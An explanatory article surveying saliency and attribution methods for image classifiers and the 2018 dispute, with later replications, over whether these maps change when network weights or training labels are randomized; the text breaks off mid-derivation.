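# Robustness and sensitivity failures of local explanation methods for deep neural networks

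## What is a local explanation, and how could it fail?

A local explanation describes which parts of one input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a neural network that classifies photographs, the explanation is usually a heatmap that is bright over the pixels the network's answer depended on and dark elsewhere. It is called local because it covers a single input rather than the model's general behavior. Researchers introduced most of the standard methods between 2013 and 2017, largely for convolutional image classifiers, which slide small learned filters across an image.

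A local explanation can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. An explanation of one prediction showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

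An explanation can expose such a fault only if it reflects the model. Since 2017, researchers have documented two ways explanations of deep networks fail. Some methods produce nearly the same heatmap after an experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Other heatmaps change greatly when the image changes imperceptibly, even though the network's prediction stays the same.

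### Scores in, scores out

A classifier is a function S that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns S(x), a list with one score per class. For a photograph, x contains the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The weights, the numbers the network learned in training, determine S.

An explanation is for one of these scores, f(x), usually that of the predicted class. An explanation method computes a list E(x) with one number for each of the d input features. This list is the attribution map, often called a saliency map when the input is an image.

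Nothing so far specifies what the numbers in E(x) should mean. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a single prediction must constrain d unknown importances, so infinitely many maps fit. Each method adds its own assumptions to choose one.

### Methods that use derivatives

Gradient-based methods pass derivatives, or modified derivatives, back through the network from the output to the input. The simplest of them stops there:

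E(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

The **gradient** map is meant to find the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, kept the largest of each pixel's three channel values.

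A known problem with using the gradient as an explanation is that it can be zero for an input that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the activation function most of these networks use. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so x gets no credit for the change it produced.

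**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

Eᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much each feature adds to the classifier's score compared with a value of zero (*Not Just a Black Box*, 2016). Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature with value zero therefore always gets an attribution of zero. If black is coded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball.

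**Integrated gradients** is Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for the flat spot. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image. The method adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients divides the difference in score between the input and the baseline among the input features, so the attributions sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in score. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

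A drawback of integrated gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with f(x) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (½, ½). With baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both results are valid, since each compares (1, 1) with a different baseline.

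**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input, where M is any gradient-based map and each gₖ is random Gaussian noise:

E(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, to remove the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. They conjectured that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. If so, a local average is more informative than the gradient at a single point. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples.

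**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal return through a ReLU unit only if the unit's input z was positive on the forward pass. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) adds the condition that the returning signal must be positive too:

R_in = R_out if z > 0 and R_out > 0; otherwise R_in = 0

Here R_out is the signal that arrives at the unit from above, and R_in is the signal passed on towards the input. The method was meant to show more sharply what excites a given unit, without anything that would lower its activation. The result is no longer the gradient of anything in the network, and Wang and colleagues note that it cannot identify negative influences on the output.

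**Grad-CAM** works at a coarser scale. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a feature map. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score over its Z positions, and adds them up:

E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a map meant to show which region of an image supports a particular class. A ReLU applied to the map discards locations that count against the class, since these probably belong to other objects. For VGG and AlexNet, two classifiers widely used at the time, the map is only 14 by 14 cells and has to be stretched to the size of the image. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

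**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) replaces derivatives with a bookkeeping rule. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sought to decompose a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. The procedure starts with the output score as the total "relevance" and hands it back layer by layer. A unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units i below it in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

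Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight that connects it to j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions, and the small constant ε prevents division by nearly zero. Practitioners often mix several such rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses this rule for the final layers of a network that classifies tissue images and another for the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps show pixels in favour of a class in red and pixels against it in blue.

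Methods with different formulas can be equivalent in some networks. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added at each unit), LRP with the ε-rule throughout reduces to gradient times input. A weakness in one method can therefore also appear in another.

### Methods that alter the input

Perturbation-based methods need no derivatives. They change the input, run the network again and record what happens to the score. **Occlusion**, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch p of the image at a time:

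E(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Its purpose is to measure directly how much the score depends on each patch.

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, covers many patches at once and fits a simple model to the results. It first divides the image into super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random subsets of them, records the score for each altered image z, and fits a linear function g of which super-pixels are present. The fit minimises

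Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is a distance, so altered images close to the original count for more, and Ω limits the number of super-pixels in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The aim was to explain any classifier from its inputs and outputs alone, faithfully in the neighbourhood of one input. It was slow: one explanation for Inception, a large image classifier from Google, took about ten minutes in 2016.

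**KernelSHAP** keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. Its target is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the features one by one, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if one drops the penalty Ω and sets

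π(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, m) · m · (M − m))

where M is the number of features, m is how many of them are present in z, and C(M, m) counts the ways to choose m features from M. The purpose is to replace LIME's hand-picked weights with ones that guarantee certain properties, among them that the attributions account for the whole prediction. The exact calculation needs all 2ᴹ combinations, so in practice the method samples some of them. The user also has to decide what an "absent" feature looks like, which is the baseline problem again.

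### A calculation by hand

The differences are easy to see with a linear function such as f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, using (0, 0) as the baseline. At the point x = (1, 2), the output is 3 − 4 = −1.

The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere. Gradient times input is (3 × 1, −2 × 2) = (3, −4). For integrated gradients, the gradient is the same at every point on the path, so the integrals are 3 and −2. Multiplying them by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 2, gives (3, −4). These values sum to −1, which equals f(x) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives half these values for the linear case because its formula includes a mistaken factor of one half.

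The other methods each give one of these two answers. SmoothGrad on the plain gradient gives (3, −2), because the gradient is constant and averaging doesn't change it. Replacing one feature at a time with zero (occlusion) gives (3, −4), as does KernelSHAP if absent features are set to zero.

Even here, where the model is completely transparent, the methods rank the two features differently. The gradient and SmoothGrad rank x₁ higher, while gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP rank x₂ higher. The first two describe the effect of changing each feature slightly, and the other four describe the effect of removing it. Disagreement between two maps is therefore not, by itself, evidence that either is wrong.

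### Two requirements

Deep networks have no correct explanation map to compare a method's output against. Researchers can still check whether the method behaves as an explanation of a particular model must, and most of these checks have relied on two requirements.

One requirement is that an explanation map should change when the network's computation changes. A map that stays the same for two networks with very different behaviour cannot help anyone find out what either does. Guided backpropagation showed early signs of failing this requirement. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues observed that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", drawn for the same photograph of a cat and a dog, looked almost alike, although the two scores are different functions of the image. Adebayo and colleagues later tested the requirement by randomizing the network's weights, and guided backpropagation failed the test.

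The wording "what the network computes" matters because weights can change without affecting the output. Doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical maps, a requirement they call implementation invariance. On that view, a method should respond only to weight changes that alter the network's outputs.

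The other requirement is that a map should not change greatly when nothing relevant to the output has changed. Suppose a doctor has a scan, a diagnosis from a network and a heatmap. If imperceptible noise in the scan would have produced the same diagnosis with a heatmap over a different region, the doctor has little reason to act on either heatmap. Sarpong and Commey state a strict version: there should be a constant L such that

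‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all pairs of inputs, so that a small step in the input permits only a small step in the map. Raw gradient maps do not satisfy this in practice, they report. The difficult word in the requirement is "relevant". An unchanged prediction does not guarantee that the network arrived at it in the same way, and a good deal of the later dispute turns on this point.

Both requirements are necessary at best, and neither establishes faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the output depends on. A blank map is perfectly stable because it is identical for every image, but it is worthless. A map of random numbers generated from the weights would be equally worthless, even though it would change with every change to the network.

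### Why looking at the map is not enough

For years, people judged these methods mainly by looking at the explanations they produced. Because they had no ground truth, Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This test is weak because it is easy to pass.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps for an Inception network with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Viewers find both convincing because both outline the object in the image. Someone who already knows that the answer is "bird" sees the bird's outline and takes it as the network's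 reason for that answer.

The comparison shows that a map that picks out the object does not necessarily reflect the model, since a procedure with no access to the model can pick out the object too. It does not prove that guided backpropagation ignores the network. A network might rely on outlines, in which case a faithful map would also look like an edge drawing.

The appearance of an explanation map, whether messy or clean, is a poor guide to its accuracy. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might accurately record how the network decides. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on which integrated gradients highlights parts of the leaf as well as the insect. The network may use the leaf as context, or the method may have put credit in the wrong place, and the map would look the same either way. A few extreme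 pixels can also leave the rest of a map almost black unless the software caps their values, for instance at the 99th percentile.

Stability is even harder to judge by eye, because a single map doesn't show what the map of a slightly different image would look like. Both requirements concern pairs of maps, and comparing pairs over many images takes a numerical measure.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

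Papers in this literature often use three measures to compare two explanation maps. **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) ranks the features in each map by score and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features in one map that are also among the k highest in the other. It leaves out lower-scoring features, which suits a user who looks only at the brightest region. **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the maps as images, patch by patch, using the patches' means, variances and covariance. It is 1 for identical images.

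To see what a score of zero means, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with gradient maps for 50 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The average rank correlation and structural similarity index (SSIM) were both within 0.001 of zero. A score well above zero does not show on its own that two maps of the same photograph share anything about the network, because they may share outlines that come from the photograph itself.

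All of these measures depend on whether we keep the signs of the scores. Suppose a method gives four features the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) for one network and (−4, 3, −2, 1) for another, so that every feature that counts in favour of the class in one network counts against it in the other. With signs, the first map ranks the features 1, 3, 4, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 4, 3, 1. The rank correlation is −1, and the two maps share none of their two highest-scoring features. If we take absolute values, both maps become (4, 3, 2, 1), the rank correlation is 1 and the overlap is complete.

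There are still decent reasons to drop the signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and suggest that the sign there depends on context, since the gradient for a ball is negative when the ball is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one. The sign is informative in MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white on black. Adebayo and colleagues computed rank correlation with and without the signs, and for integrated gradients the two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same randomized networks.

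## Do explanations change when the network's learned weights are made random?

A network whose learned weights are replaced with random numbers can no longer classify images, so a map that explained the trained network should no longer fit. The weight randomization test checks whether the map changes. The first results appeared in 2018. By the end of that year, two inventors of one of the tested methods had disputed them, and the original team had published a larger study that changed some of the conclusions.

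### The workshop experiment

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper from Google Brain, introduced the test. The researchers used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and two small networks trained on MNIST digits, one convolutional and one fully connected. They took 200 images from each dataset. The ImageNet images came from 10 varied classes, including banjos and scuba diving, and the trained network classified about 97% of similar images correctly.

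Top-down randomization starts at the output layer. The experimenters replace that layer's weights with small random numbers, leave everything below as training left it, recompute the map for every test image and compare it with the original. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weight remains. Write θ for the trained weights and θₖ for the same weights with the top k layers randomized. Step k then gives one number:

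rₖ = average over images x of ρ(|E(x; θ)|, |E(x; θₖ)|)

Here ρ is the rank correlation, and the bars denote the absolute value of each score. For a method that depends on what the network learned, rₖ should fall early, because the output layer determines which learned features count towards which class. The team also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to see how much the map depends on each layer by itself.

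The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, no matter how much of the network the team randomized. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation with the original maps fell at first, then held steady as the team randomized the middle blocks of Inception. The MNIST networks gave similar results.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. In the abstract on Google's research site, they limit this conclusion to several methods. They suspected that the explanations mostly reflect low-level features such as edges, which a convolutional network picks up even with random weights.

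If the claim held, it would be serious for anyone who used these maps to debug a network.

### Black pixels and missing signs

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, the method they had developed with Qiqi Yan. They attributed the high correlation to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that integrated gradients must score as zero.

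With a black baseline, a black pixel scores exactly zero in every network, trained or random, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so two maps of the same image match on those pixels whatever the network's weights are, and the rank correlation counts this as agreement.

For example, suppose a ten-pixel image has eight black pixels, which score 0 in both maps. The other two pixels score 5 and 9 in one map but 9 and 5 in the other. The eight zeros share the average rank of 4.5, and the other two pixels take ranks 9 and 10. The rank correlation is 39.5/40.5, or about 0.98, even though the only two pixels whose scores the network could influence are in opposite order in the two maps.

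The same thing happens with long lists. Take two lists of random positive numbers and set the same fraction p of the entries to zero in both. The zeros sit together at the bottom of both rankings and the rest are scattered above them, so the rank correlation is about

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

The correlation is 0 when p, the fraction of entries that are zero in both lists, is 0. It rises to 0.86 when p = 0.5 and 0.98 when p = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found the pattern by simulation, with the correlation already above 0.8 when half of the entries were zero in both lists. We can therefore learn very little about integrated gradients from its near-perfect correlations on MNIST.

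They then repeated the top-down test on 50 MNIST images with the two choices changed. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Black pixels distort this correlation little because they rank near the middle, between the pixels with positive scores and those with negative scores.

The correlation between absolute values, computed over only the non-black pixels, dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was made random, then levelled off at around 0.4.

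The correlation between the trained network's map and the randomized network's map is not 0 because the formula for integrated gradients contains the image itself. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, so each map amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers. Bright pixels tend to score high in any such map. A pixel of brightness 1 outranks a pixel of brightness 0.1 unless its random multiplier is less than a tenth the size of the other pixel's. Sundararajan and Taly measured an average correlation of 0.424 between two such maps, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The trained network's map therefore resembles the randomized network's map about as much as two random reweightings of the same image resemble each other.

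This addresses the claim about the scores better than the claim about the pictures. One should expect a correlation of 0.4 if the learned weights contribute nothing to the similarity. But a person looking at an unsigned heatmap still sees that similarity.

Sundararajan and Taly attribute the apparent similarity between the trained and randomized networks' maps to how the maps were displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores in separate channels, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as more of the weights were randomized. The trained network's map covered whole strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed.

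An ordinary heatmap also hides the size of the scores, because the software stretches each map to fill the same brightness range. In the randomized networks, the sum of the scores approached zero. By completeness, this sum equals the total difference in output to be explained, so a viewer who saw only the stretched map would not know that there was almost no difference to explain.

The reply covers only one method and one dataset, as its authors acknowledge, although they expect the same problems elsewhere. They claim only that the workshop paper had not shown local explanations to be untrustworthy, not that they themselves have shown the explanations to be trustworthy. They also agree that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that carelessly made pictures lose information.

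### Seventeen blocks and four measures

Adebayo and colleagues addressed these objections in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper at the end of 2018. They again tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on MNIST, and added Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They divided Inception into 17 blocks, from the output layer down to the first convolution, and randomized them in turn by resetting each block's filter weights, biases and normalization-layer variables. The results were the same whether the random values came from a uniform or a truncated normal distribution.

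The main change was how they compared maps. They computed the rank correlation with and without signs. For ImageNet they added SSIM and the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in small cells of each map.

The gradient passed because its maps changed when the weights were randomized, and Grad-CAM also passed. In the workshop paper, however, the gradient was among the methods whose maps changed little as the middle blocks were randomized.

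The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how similarity was measured. After the weights in several blocks of Inception were randomized, the maps still showed the shape of a junco, a small songbird, and they remained similar to the original maps by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception, the signed curves for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide, so integrated gradients does no worse than the plain gradient on that measure.

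Both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. Randomizing the weights changes the signed scores but leaves the outline mostly intact, so neither version of the correlation is enough by itself. After randomization, a user who wants to know which pixels counted for or against the class would see a very different map, while a user who only wants to know where the network "looked" would see much the same one.

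Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight randomization test. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in the published version that the two methods "show no change regardless of model degradation" on any network or dataset. They also reported that, for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

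That result was overstated. In a correction posted with their code, Adebayo and colleagues state that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers does distort the map. They add that the map from a fully random network still looks very much like the input image, and that the paper's overall findings stand. This seems fair for the main point, since the higher layers contain most of what distinguishes one class from another. The paper's later revision still contains the "no change" sentence, but given the correction, the paper is not evidence that guided backpropagation is insensitive to all the weights.

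An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues had already asked whether they had implemented guided backpropagation correctly, because the submitted description did not match the method. The reviewer also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but in one corner of a figure it was not. Grad-CAM's map changes when the weights change, so Guided Grad-CAM should change at least somewhat too. The evidence that Guided Grad-CAM fails completely is therefore weaker than the evidence against guided backpropagation.

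The choice of measure also affects the results for methods that passed. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's curve on Inception is at the top of the chart with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. SSIM alone would therefore not have distinguished Grad-CAM, which passes, from the other two, which fail. The paper sets no threshold for passing, and the verdicts rest on considering several curves and the pictures together.

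### Networks trained on shuffled labels

The label randomization test compares two trained networks, rather than using one with random weights, which nobody would deploy. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them. This is possible because large networks can memorize arbitrary labels, but on new images such a network does no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

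The two networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same images, but only one was trained with labels related to those images. If a method gives similar maps for both networks, the maps cannot explain how an image's content relates to its class. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to randomly reassigning the diagnoses of a set of CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

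The results, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST only, resembled those of the weight test:

- The maps from the gradient and from SmoothGrad changed substantially. Grad-CAM's also changed and became more disconnected.
- Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.
- Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign. The digit remained clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could take the map from the shuffled network for a legitimate explanation.

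The visible digit is weak evidence against the last two methods, for the reason Sundararajan and Taly gave. Adebayo and colleagues accept that the effect is particularly strong on images with a black background, but they also saw it on Fashion MNIST.

Another reviewer doubted the logic of the shuffled-label test. To memorize shuffled labels, a network has to tell the training images apart, and the features that identify a particular 3 may be the same ones that identify 3s in general. A faithful method could then highlight the same strokes whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see some difference, but still wanted a fuller discussion after reading the authors' response. The objection does not apply to the weight test, because the randomized network in that test has memorized nothing.

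### The conclusions the authors drew

Adebayo and colleagues argue for matching explanation methods to tasks; they do not propose a score for ranking the methods. Every method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. A method is unsuitable for a task that depends on something to which its maps are insensitive. Debugging a model depends on the weights, so a method whose maps stay the same when the weights are made random cannot help with debugging. Such a method is also unsuitable for finding outliers in the data or explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that a model has learned.

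A method that fails this test may still be useful in some cases. A map that does not depend on the weights may still depend on the architecture, and a convolutional network's architecture favours certain features even before training. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a map where knowledge of the architecture is enough for a useful explanation, though it is hard to think of many practical cases.

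Adebayo and colleagues did not conclude that the gradient or Grad-CAM gives correct explanations. As Sarpong and Commey note, a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand. Adebayo and colleagues also did not reject the methods with split results. They hoped the paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Their abstract makes the stronger claim that some methods are independent of the model, which the later correction contradicts for guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also dispute that even a clear failure proves insensitivity, arguing that the choice of task confounds the result.

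### Later runs of the weight test

Researchers still use the test to check new methods, and they report numbers, whereas the 2018 papers mostly gave curves. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied top-down randomization to two convolutional classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 565 ImageNet images. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute scores from each trained network and those from a copy with every convolutional and fully connected layer randomized.

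| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The pattern from 2018 holds up fairly well. Grad-CAM keeps almost nothing of the original ranking, and the gradient keeps little. Integrated gradients and LRP with the ε-rule keep more, but the correlations are modest. On photographs without a large black background, the correlations for integrated gradients are far below the values of almost 1 that started the dispute. The ResNet-50 figures need some caution because the normalization layers kept their trained values, so that network was not completely random.

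*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes a more limited test, which randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after with their signs kept. The correlation was 0.10 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for gradient times input, but 0.999 for deconvolution, the older method on which guided backpropagation builds. This strongly supports the finding that such methods ignore the higher layers. The correlation for plain gradient maps was 0.42, well above that for integrated gradients, probably because these maps usually consist of absolute values and so have no signs that randomization could change.

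The order was reversed when the same experiment was scored with SSIM. The score was 0.48 for deconvolution and 0.58 for integrated gradients, so the deconvolution map had changed more by that measure. A report that a method "passed the sanity check" means little unless it states which similarity measure was used and how the signs of the attributions were treated.

Results are mixed for data other than photographs of everyday objects. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compared a trained weather-forecasting model with five randomized copies, and both integrated gradients and gradient times input did well.

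SmoothGrad did worse in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a crop disease classifier. On 40 pictures from four apple classes, randomizing the classifier layer reduced Grad-CAM's correlation with the original map to 0.39. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.75 at that stage and 0.81 after the next block was randomized. It fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were randomized too.

The sample is small, but it shows that the verdict on a method can depend heavily on how many layers are randomized before the maps are compared. If *FedXCrop* had compared only the trained network with a fully random one, it would have found a correlation of 0.26 for SmoothGrad and might have passed the method. The intermediate steps show that the map hardly changes when the layers that turn features into a diagnosis are randomized. *FedXCrop* therefore counts SmoothGrad as a partial failure and advises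 readers to consider this when judging how often its maps point to the diseased part of the leaf.

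## Why do some methods draw nearly the same map whatever the weights?

The methods that failed the randomization tests all use at least some of the network's weights, unlike an edge detector, which uses none. With some of these methods, new weights change the scores, but the map still looks like the input. With others, the early layers shape the map and the later layers hardly affect it. The second fault is more serious for anyone trying to explain a decision, because the later layers separate the classes.

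Four mechanisms explain most of this, and they apply to different methods.

### Multiplying by the input

The dispute over MNIST has already brought out this mechanism: with random weights and a black baseline, an integrated gradients map amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the product is exact:

E(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ w

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The plain gradient is w alone, so random weights turn it into white noise. The product still resembles the image.

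To see why, let u be a vector of independent random numbers that average zero and all come from the same distribution. Then

mean of xᵢuᵢ = 0, but mean of |xᵢuᵢ| = |xᵢ| · mean of |uᵢ|

The signed scores contain nothing systematic about the image, but their absolute values, on average, reproduce it. This explains why the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero while the bird's outline stayed visible.

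Adebayo and colleagues checked the argument without a network. They multiplied an image by two independent random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated both products.

The mechanism also affects methods whose formulas look quite different. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP with the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input, and so does DeepLIFT if its reference is zero and it uses the "Rescale" rule.

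Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, found the effect in a trained network too. They drew gradient times input maps of a handwritten 3 for several digit labels, and the 3 was clearly visible in every map. To fix this, they make the labels compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score only if no other label gives it a higher one, and its negative score only if no other label gives it a lower one. With random weights no label has an advantage, so with 1,000 classes almost every pixel loses its score. On VGG-19 the map went nearly blank when they randomized any layer. The method therefore passes the test, but this is fairly weak evidence that its maps are correct, because the competition would blank out a random network's map whether or not it keeps the right pixels in a trained one.

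### Convolution marks edges without training

A convolutional network can also put outlines into a map that does not multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ ReLU((w∗x)(i, j)), summed over all positions (i, j)

Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filter outputs, one for each position where the filter covers it. In the output at (i + k, j + l), its brightness is multiplied by the weight w(k, l). The ReLU passes the derivative on only if that output is positive, so let a be 1 where it is and 0 where it is not. The chain rule then gives

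∂f/∂x(i, j) = Σ a(i + k, j + l) · w(k, l), summed over k, l = −1, 0, 1

The gradient in this formula depends only on nine on-off switches, so it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values, and the pixel's own brightness does not appear. In a flat region all nine outputs are equal, so the switches are all on or all off, and the gradient is the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some switches can be on while others are off, which gives the gradient a different value.

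A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Take the brightnesses 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, with the row continuing unchanged on both sides, and a filter whose output at pixel i is 3xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. The output is 5 in the bright region and 1 in the dark region. At the two pixels next to the drop it is −7 and −3, so the ReLU switches off there. The gradient along the row is

1, 1, 2, 3, −1, −2, 1, 1

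The two flat regions get the same value although one is five times as bright, and the edge stands out. If we reverse the row to go from dark to bright, no output is negative and the gradient is 1 everywhere, so this filter marks only edges that go from bright to dark. Other weights would mark other edges with other values, but no choice of weights can mark a spot inside a flat region.

Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar happens in stacked layers. The example cannot explain why guided backpropagation does worse than the gradient, because the two methods are identical in it. Adding up the outputs sends a signal of +1 back to every unit, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove. In a deep classifier, the returning signals have both signs, and the plain gradient passes the randomization test.

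The example does show how an untrained architecture can act as a prior, favouring certain features. As further evidence, Adebayo and colleagues cite findings that untrained networks can supply useful features for classifying images, and that a randomly initialized network fitted to a single image can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts, with no other training data.

### Guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

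Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation on a random network approximately returns the network's input. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c.

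Consider one patch y of the image. Let wᵢ be the i-th filter and vᵢ the weight that connects its output on this patch to the class score. Guided backpropagation sends the following sum back to the patch:

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · wᵢ · [1 if wᵢ · y > 0, otherwise 0]

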